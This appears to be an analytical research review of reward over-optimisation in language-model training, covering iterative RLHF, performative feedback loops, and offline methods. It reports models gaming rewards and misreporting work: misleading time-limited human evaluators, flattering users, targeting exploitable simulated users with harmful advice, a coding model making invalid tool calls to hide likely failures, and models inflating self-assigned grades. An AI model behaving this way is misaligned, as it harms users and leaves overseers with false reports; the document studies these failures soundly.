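Starting each round from the previous round's policy, as the k-round formula assumes, worked worst. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied after prolonged optimisation. Blended starting points gave steady improvement on average, but the most badly over-optimised runs did not recover.

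These results don't refute the formula, which predicts gains from dividing a given distance into short rounds, because the first round here continued well past its peak. But they suggest that a developer should stop each round early or return to the reference policy, since a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already gone wrong.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence. Retraining only let the policy move further before the reward model failed.

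### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can go wrong even when the new judgements are correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy that treats each reward model as fixed will keep exploiting the model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting outputs can reinforce those errors. They call this alignment collapse.

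In one simulation, the policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a single best point, and true quality fell steeply away from that point. The reward model, a small neural network, trained on a rolling set of 50 recent outputs labelled with their exact true quality. The policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away. This collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models substantially reduced it. A small network may become less accurate on other outputs as it corrects its errors on recent ones, although the simulation doesn't isolate this cause.

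Their remedy is to consider how retraining on an output would change its score. Let r be the reward model's score, U the output's true quality and η the step size. One training step on that output changes its score by about

−η × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in the reward model's parameters. The score of an overrated output would fall, so the method penalises that output in advance. It gives an underrated output a bonus. A developer doesn't know U, but she can estimate the correction from the change in the output's score between the last two versions of the reward model.

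Gauthier and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and 500 rounds of retraining, using another Llama model to supply the preferences. A separate model then compared the finished policies' answers to 817 questions. The version that used the true preferences in its correction beat ordinary retraining by 440 wins to 256, with 121 ties. However, when choosing which answers to learn from, this version had information that ordinary retraining lacked.

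The version that estimated the correction won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The researchers also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited its capacity, and limited capacity made collapse most likely in the simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence that retraining on correct judgements often backfires in practice.

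The exact version of their correction could also create a new problem, because it rewards any output that would make the retrained reward model score the policy higher overall, whether or not the output is good. The language-model tests used a simplified version based on how retraining would change an output's own score.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts during training to changes in the policy's internal representations. It describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the policy kept apologising, which raised its scores, until training collapsed. Faster updates might catch this problem sooner, but only if the update signal distinguishes needless apologies from useful ones.

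### Errors that the judges make

Unlike fresh comparisons from a gold reward, comparisons from people contain human error. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from people fooled in the same way would have strengthened the error.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether the model had produced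 them before or after training.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated the checks evaluators tended to make.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
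|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. On programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not seem to be trying less hard. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read but could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

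As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the misleading answers.

With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged the trained model's answers more often than chance. Retraining a reward model on those judgements would tend to raise the scores of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues trained against a fixed reward and did not test retraining, but their results suggest that fresh feedback could make this kind of error worse.

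The evaluators struggled partly because of the time limit. They had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and even before training they were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions. The correct answers came from groups of people with no time limit. Slower judging, or better tools for checking answers, might restore much of the benefit of retraining.

The same concern applies to the comparison by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers supplied the preference labels used for training and also judged the finished policies, so their preference for the retrained policy can't reveal mistakes that both sets of judgements share.

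### Repeated selection against the same checks

Repeatedly retraining a reward model on feedback from the same judges can make those judges less useful as a check, even if their standards never change. Suppose the reward model overrates 100 kinds of bad answer, and the judges can recognise 90 of them. As the policy exploits these errors, retraining on fresh comparisons corrects the 90 that the judges recognise. The other ten remain, and a final inspection by the same judges finds nothing wrong because they can't recognise any of those ten.

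A related problem arises when a developer repeats whole training runs until a model passes a test. Suppose the test passes every good model and one bad model in ten. If half of all runs produce a good model, about 9% of the models that pass are bad. If only one run in 100 does, about 91% are bad. Repeating independent runs doesn't change these percentages, but a long series of failures suggests that good models are rare, which makes an eventual pass weaker evidence that the model is good.

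If developers find and fix the cause of each failure, later runs are more likely to produce good models, and passing the test later may be stronger evidence of a good model than passing it early. But if they only adjust training until a model passes, they may be selecting for models that exploit the test's errors. To guard against this, they can keep a separate test, with different judges, out of both training and model selection, and use it for a final check. If they keep changing the model in response to the results of this final check, they will be optimizing against that test too.

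## Systems that change the source of their own training data

In most of the experiments so far, an answer would have received the same judgement at the end of a run as at the start. A deployed system can change how its answers are judged, because a chatbot talks to the people who rate it and an agent that uses a computer may be able to access the program that scores it.

A system can change its own future training data through three channels:

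- Sampling: the policy determines which outputs get a score, as in any online run.
- People: the policy's outputs change what users or graders approve of, or which of them stay to give feedback.
- The grader or environment: the policy's actions change the scoring program, the information it receives, or the records that later enter a dataset.

When a reward model is frozen and only receives text, the policy can influence its training data only through the answers it samples, because no answer changes how the next one is scored. Freezing gives less protection against an agent that can edit files on the machine where the reward model runs.

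### Why earlier accuracy tests stop applying

If a score's error stays within a fixed limit across all outputs, the harm from unbounded optimisation is also limited. The limit on error still holds when the policy changes which outputs are sampled, because it covers every output the policy could produce. It can fail when the people or the grader change, because the error on the same output may grow.

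Suppose users approve of 80% of accurate answers that contradict them and 60% of inaccurate answers that flatter them, so their ratings rank the two kinds correctly. After a few months with a flattering chatbot, the same users approve of 65% of the accurate answers and 75% of the flattering ones. The answers are no better or worse than before, but the inaccurate ones now get higher ratings. No test of the ratings before deployment would have revealed the problem.

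*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses two statistical terms for these changes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the outcome that goes with a given input. A news site causes covariate shift in its audience if it drives away moderate readers, and concept shift if it changes a reader's interests.

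If judges' standards shift, retraining on their new judgements reproduces the shift instead of correcting it. But some shifts are desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision-warning system for drivers that changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. Similarly, a chatbot that taught its users to spot weak arguments would make their ratings more useful.

### Stable models and optimal models

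Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of models that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed data distribution. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. The average loss of a deployed model, which they call performative risk, is

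PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model's parameters affect both its loss on a given dataset and the source of the data. A developer who retrains fits the next model to data from the current model, taking those data as given. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is its loss on the data it would itself produce.

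Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic can describe a chatbot. Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 30% of plain ones. A model with one parameter, θ, predicts approval rates of 50% + θ for flattering answers and 50% − θ for plain ones. Once deployed, the model shows users more of what it predicts they will like, which raises their approval of flattering answers by a quarter of θ and lowers their approval of plain ones by the same amount.

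The developer starts with θ = 0. Approval of flattery is 70% in the data, so the first retraining sets θ to 20 percentage points. Deploying that model raises approval to 75%, and the second retraining sets θ to 25 points.

| Model | θ (points) | Predicted approval of flattery | Approval after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
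| Second retraining | 25 | 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| Stable | 26.7 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Each retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable model. The stable model's predictions match fresh data exactly, so a developer who checks them will find no error, even though approval of flattery is 6.7 points higher than it was before the first deployment.

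The optimal model overstates approval by ten points but still has the lowest error, because its exaggerated predictions make users' reactions more uniform and so easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the loss, and it has influenced users more than any of the other four models.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also give conditions under which all stable and optimal models lie close together.

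*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the data respond more strongly to the deployed model and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, and suppose that deploying a model sets z to 0.75θ. For a fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and drives it towards zero. But the performative risk, which is each model's loss on the data it produces, is −θ²/4, and this is highest at zero.

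*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this field, describes a regularised form of retraining that prevents large changes between versions. This can help retraining converge, but it doesn't ensure a better result. If the chatbot in the example moved only half as far at each retraining, it would still reach the same stable model, but later.

The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. This is doubtful for chatbots, because users remember earlier models. If a flattering model is replaced after a year by its plainer predecessor, users may rate the predecessor lower than they used to.

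### When selection rewards a learner for shifting its data

In the chatbot example, retraining moved users, but it didn't favour models for doing so. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm does favour models for changing their own data. They call the incentive to change the data hidden if doing so would improve performance but the algorithm doesn't learn to do it.

Their first test is a prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the immediate expected error. Guessing above 0.5 for one target removes the random variation from the other at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it lowers the total error over time if it removes more variance than that. Ordinary gradient descent learned to guess zero because it adjusts to each error without accounting for the effect on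 later data.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

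The incentive appeared with population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, while randomly varying settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to make their later data easier or more rewarding. They didn't have to plan ahead, because a learner that happened to cooperate in one round was better placed in the next, and the selection step copied it.

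Even without selection among learners, simple Q-learning that was also set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its previous move, so its data mostly showed cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, and defection following defection, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so the benefit of changing an environment goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping brought the behaviour in both tests close to its normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one case with ten learners and selection after every step.

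Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service. In the simulation, seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. The simulated readers were designed to be impressionable, so the result shows that selection can increase such shifts, but not how strongly real readers respond.

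A company that compares candidate chatbots in live tests and releases the one with the best ratings is also running a selection loop. If a test lasts long enough for a candidate to affect its users' tastes, part of the winner's score may come from that effect, even if training did not account for it.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

User ratings are free for a developer to collect, and a conversation often reveals something about the person rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a policy learns from such ratings, using other language models to play the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each iteration, the latest policy talked with the simulated users, who rated the conversations thumbs up or down. The researchers then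 trained the next policy on the rated conversations with KTO, which learns from single ratings instead of the pairs DPO needs.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the policy learned to give them within a few iterations. It encouraged users who wanted to abuse drugs, told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

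Most real people would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy-like conversations in which only a fraction of the users were exploitable. Background descriptions made these users appear gullible or dependent and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

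The other 98% of users didn't prevent this because the policy could give harmful answers only to the exploitable ones. Suppose a harmful answer raises approval by 50 percentage points among exploitable users and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. Giving it to everyone lowers average approval by 48 points, but giving it only to exploitable users raises the average by one point. The policy can gain that point if anything in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. Paid graders are harder to target because the policy's input usually contains no information about who will judge the answer.

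Such targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are exploitable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no exploitable user. The model trained with that share of exploitable users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

One of the two main safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

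The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to talk customers out of booking instead. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed much of the openly harmful content, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

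Most of these simulated users had fixed habits, so the policy found existing weaknesses in its raters rather than creating new ones. The exception was a task in which the policy's advice affected what a user did, and the outcome affected the user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. Their experiments are good evidence that training can teach a policy to single out a small group of exploitable users, but they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot changes people's standards over months of use.

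### Ratings from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a policy on reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

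They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy on predicted hearts along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, the larger increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 responses.

Both versions scored lower on safety than the version trained without hearts, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and over-optimised versions repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the policy probably learned to imitate those endings, which would be a case of causal Goodhart.

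The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but hearts were an incomplete measure of quality. The correlation of 0.95 did not show this because it measured how well the model predicted hearts, and it was calculated from chatbot versions that had never been trained to get them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

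OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

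OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so readers can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. It also gives no evidence that users' standards had changed. Users' existing preference for agreement would be enough to explain the sycophancy.

The account is clearer about why testing failed. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its live tests, so part of the testing had the same weakness as the training signal.

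### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on live user interactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

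In live tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are the company's own, and its post includes no comparison with training on a fixed dataset.

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. One involved invalid tool calls, such as a broken command to read a file. Cursor had originally discarded any example containing one, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Penalties for failed attempts made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, which probably made invalid calls more likely, even though the discarded examples didn't directly reinforce them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

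Part of Composer's reward depended on the code it edited. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Both cases involve influence over the data pipeline more than over people. The invalid calls removed failures from the next dataset, so a developer who checked only the remaining examples would have overestimated the model's success. For example, if the model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and makes invalid calls on 30 of the 40 failures, the success rate in the remaining data is 86%.

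Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploitation is easier to catch because real users complain when their work isn't done. This seems right for code that doesn't run, but is less convincing for flattery, which may please the user. They also argue that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but this assumes that the proxy has no flaws.

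Cursor updates the model quickly partly to keep its training data close to what the current model produces. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make over-optimisation more likely. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that heavily shuffled replay usually did worse than the original online run. The short cycle also lets changes in the source of the data feed back into training within hours.

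### Tampering with the reward process

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses systems that can influence how their reward is produced. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and separates it from gaming, where the agent exploits flaws in the reward function without changing it. A chatbot that writes long answers because its reward model overrates length is gaming the reward, but it would be tampering if it edited the scoring program.

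An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. It can change the reward function, either by altering the code or by influencing the feedback that trains it, which is called feedback tampering. It can also change the information the function receives. If users' ratings train the reward model, changing what users approve of could be feedback tampering, although it is hard to distinguish improper influence from ordinary persuasion.

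In one example, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses reward for each rock. If the agent can change the reward function so that rocks also earn reward, it may earn more by doing so than by looking for diamonds. One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, whatever function it expects to have later. The agent then expects no benefit from changing the function, because the current one gives no credit for collecting rocks.

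Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards, which is clearest in online training. They expect many of their results to hold in some form for offline training but don't work out the details. Their analysis identifies when an agent could gain from tampering, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn to tamper through ordinary training.

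In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a very simple case in which models set their own reward. They proved that if a model can always get the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work gets at most r < 1, then manipulation is worth at least 1 − r more at that step, however much the model discounts the future.

One study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on sentiment classification, simple arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model answered and then graded itself, and the grade became its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. A control condition used an outside reward and no self-grading.

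When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that didn't depend on the reward. The gap was smaller on sentiment classification, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

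The result shows that a score can lose all meaning when the policy controls the measurement. But writing down a high number requires no discovery, so it is easier than finding a weakness in a separate grading program. Williams and colleagues note that a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, which studied the step from sycophancy to reward tampering, found tampering only in very rare cases, after a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. The arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file falls between these cases in difficulty, because the models had to change a file but had easy access to it.

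Separating the grader from the policy removes the direct incentive to inflate self-assessments. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for more capable models, which could still inflate them to influence later decisions about training or release.

### Fixed datasets from the last release

Offline training prevents a policy from changing its data during a run, but if each new dataset consists of conversations with the last deployed model, that model's influence on users and records carries over into the new dataset. This happened in the flattery example, where every retraining used a dataset fixed in advance and approval of flattery still rose from 70% to nearly 77%.

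Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users is a more realistic example of the same thing. In each iteration, they collected a batch of conversations from the latest policy, then trained the next policy on it. Each iteration on its own was close to offline training, yet harmful behaviour developed within a few iterations.

A feedback loop can form even if nobody's standards change. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) examines successive generations of models trained on data that earlier generations produced. Output diversity fell by about 36% with either no fresh data or only 1%. More fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

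A developer could look for a similar effect in users by comparing how varied users' own messages are from one release to the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies this kind of measure to a year of ChatGPT conversations with about 167,000 users, and treats a loss of diversity in their ideas as an early sign of a feedback loop. A decline could also have other causes, such as a change in who uses the service or what they use it for.

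Keeping data from before the first deployment reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. If half of every dataset in the flattery example came from that period, θ would settle at about 22.9 points instead of 26.7, and approval of flattery would still rise from 70% to 75.7%. Slower releases give developers more time to notice such a change, but if users respond to each model in the same way, two releases a year apart would change users as much as two updates five hours apart.

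## When a fixed dataset limits over-optimisation

DPO on a fixed dataset can move probability to outputs that nobody judged, so fixing the data isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation. A fixed dataset does limit it when four conditions hold:

- The data cover the kinds of output that the finished policy will produce.
- The training objective imitates the data, or penalises the policy for leaving them, and doesn't reward it for guesses about outputs the data lack.
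- The labels are right for the outputs in the data.
- Nobody later searches for high scores under a reward fitted to the same data.

The first two can partly substitute for each other, because a method that penalises unfamiliar outputs needs less coverage.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

Q-learning on a fixed dataset favours actions whose values it has overestimated, and it can't correct the estimates by trying those actions. A pessimistic method lowers an estimate when it is based on few data. The simplest version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. Suppose one action has 100 examples and an estimated value of 1.0, and another has a single example and an estimated value of 1.5. With a penalty of 1/√n, the values become 0.9 and 0.5, so the learner picks the action with 100 examples.

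Counting fails when nearly every situation is new. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids it by adding a multiple of this quantity to the usual loss:

ln(sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a))) − Q(s, recorded action).

The first term is close to the highest estimate in the situation, so reducing the difference pushes high estimates down and holds the recorded action's estimate up. The ordinary loss also pulls the estimates for recorded actions back towards their targets. An action missing from the data has no target, so its estimate falls until it is no longer among the highest, even if the action is excellent.

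For language models, the chi-squared divergence can play the same role. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error on the reference policy's outputs. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that a policy's proxy gain and true gain differ by at most σ√χ², where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a developer picks the policy π with the highest value of proxy gain minus σ√χ². For any other policy π′,

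true gain of π ≥ proxy gain of π − σ√χ²(π) ≥ proxy gain of π′ − σ√χ²(π′) ≥ true gain of π′ − 2σ√χ²(π′).

The last expression involves only the divergence of π′, so the data need to cover only one good policy well. Song and colleagues proved that DPO, by contrast, needs coverage of every policy it might reach.

If the reward model overrates the useless output that occurs once in 10,000 by 2 points and makes no other error, σ is 0.02. A policy that always gives this output gains 2 points of proxy reward, but √χ² is about 100, so the penalty is also 2 points and cancels the gain. If the reference policy is correct 20% of the time, moving all the probability to correct answers makes them five times as common. √χ² is then 2, and the chosen policy falls short of that ideal by at most 0.08 points. For the same flaw, the bound for online training with a KL penalty was about 200 points times a constant.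 But the developer has to know σ, and a sample of 1,000 outputs would probably not include the overrated one.

In 2024 Huang and colleagues introduced χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the DPO loss. If ρ is the factor by which training has multiplied an output's probability, the implicit reward is λ ln ρ in DPO and λ(ρ + ln ρ) in χPO. An implicit reward of 10λ therefore makes an output about 22,000 times as common under DPO, but only about 8 times as common under χPO. In the earlier three-output example, a policy that nearly always gave the useless output had the same DPO loss, 0.41, as one that nearly always gave the best output. With χPO, the first policy's loss is still 0.41, but the second's is 0.34.

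The guarantee for χPO requires data that cover at least one good policy, graders whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a network that can represent the method's target policy. In the earlier test of importance weighting, χPO resisted over-optimisation, as the theory suggests, but it wasn't better than plain DPO overall.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can be strong enough that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data from simulated robots and similar tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On some datasets the agents still learned to behave well. One-legged hopping robots often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and in a few cases better than robots trained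 on the true reward.

The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. When the hopping robot falls, the recording stops, so the dataset doesn't show what happens next. (Li and colleagues also removed the final step of these recordings when they used wrong rewards.) A pessimistic learner assigns low value to situations with no data, and it can only avoid them by staying upright. This works even when hopping forward earns a negative reward, as long as the penalty for leaving the data is larger. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Plain imitation lacks it because an imitator copies every step, including those that led to falls.

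The result depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Behaviour after training on wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Longer recordings show better behaviour | Often good with the most pessimistic methods |
| Only near-optimal behaviour | Mostly as good as the expert |
| Varied behaviour from several policies | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Recordings of equal length and mixed quality | Usually no better than imitation |

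Conservative Q-learning was among the less robust of the five methods tested, and with wrong rewards it often failed on a two-legged walking robot.

These results complicate the advice to collect data that cover as much as possible. Wider coverage raises the best performance that a correct reward can produce, but it also means that a wrong reward can lead to more kinds of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues also warn that even the correct reward may not help if staying within the data means behaving badly.

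A developer could use this effect by deleting unwanted behaviour from the dataset. Li and colleagues removed every recorded step that carried a safety cost from the data for a set of simulated safety tasks, then trained agents with two ordinary offline methods. The agents did about as well as those trained with the best specialised safety methods, except on one group of tasks where most methods struggled. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

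Preference data for chatbots probably offer much less of this protection. Graders rejected half of the answers in a set of comparisons, so a policy can stay within the data and still give poor answers. It needs accurate labels to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

### Text with a label for good or bad

Conditional training uses labels without training the policy to maximise a reward. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence or line of the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The model learned to predict the text and the markers together. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

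Bayes' rule shows how far this can move a model. If the model fits the data perfectly,

P(text, given "good") = P(text) × P("good", given text) / P("good").

The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1, so no text becomes more than 1/P("good") times as common. If half the data carry the "good" marker, a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 sentences and is always mislabelled "good" rises to at most two in 10,000. Quantilisation imposes the same limit, which weakens over long texts in the same way. Dearnaley makes the same point informally in the comments on *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, saying that a model that learns two categories lacks the gradient towards the very "best" output that carries a reward-maximising policy out of its data.

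Korbak and colleagues tested the method on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text, with separate runs for offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Deleting low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Two offline reinforcement learning methods, which gave high-scoring text more weight, helped only slightly.

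Models leaked less personal information when the labels were introduced earlier in pretraining. The leak score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The models were still vulnerable when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad outputs, and the scores were still rising after ten rounds of this search.

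The scoring programs that labelled the training text also evaluated the finished models, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors in the labels themselves. It also provides little evidence about online training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after pretraining but left it out because their version did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A classifier rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote moderately harmful text with explanations of the risks, and turned the worst text into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. The researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. During generation, a filter discarded the half of the candidate continuations after which the model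 assigned the tag the highest probability, then chose among the rest by ordinary likelihood.

The main measure was how often the model complied with harmful requests. A commenter on Dearnaley's post gives these figures from the paper's chart:

| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After further training on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
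| Safety pretraining with the filter | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues describe their model as robust to the harmless maths training, which undid most of the safety tuning in the ordinary model. The commenter objects that the maths training restored 88% of the original rate in the ordinary model, and 80% and 72% in the other two. This seems right. The safety-pretrained model ended with a lower rate mainly because it started with one, and much of the final difference came from the filter. Dearnaley replies that it was still the safest of the three at every stage, which is also true.

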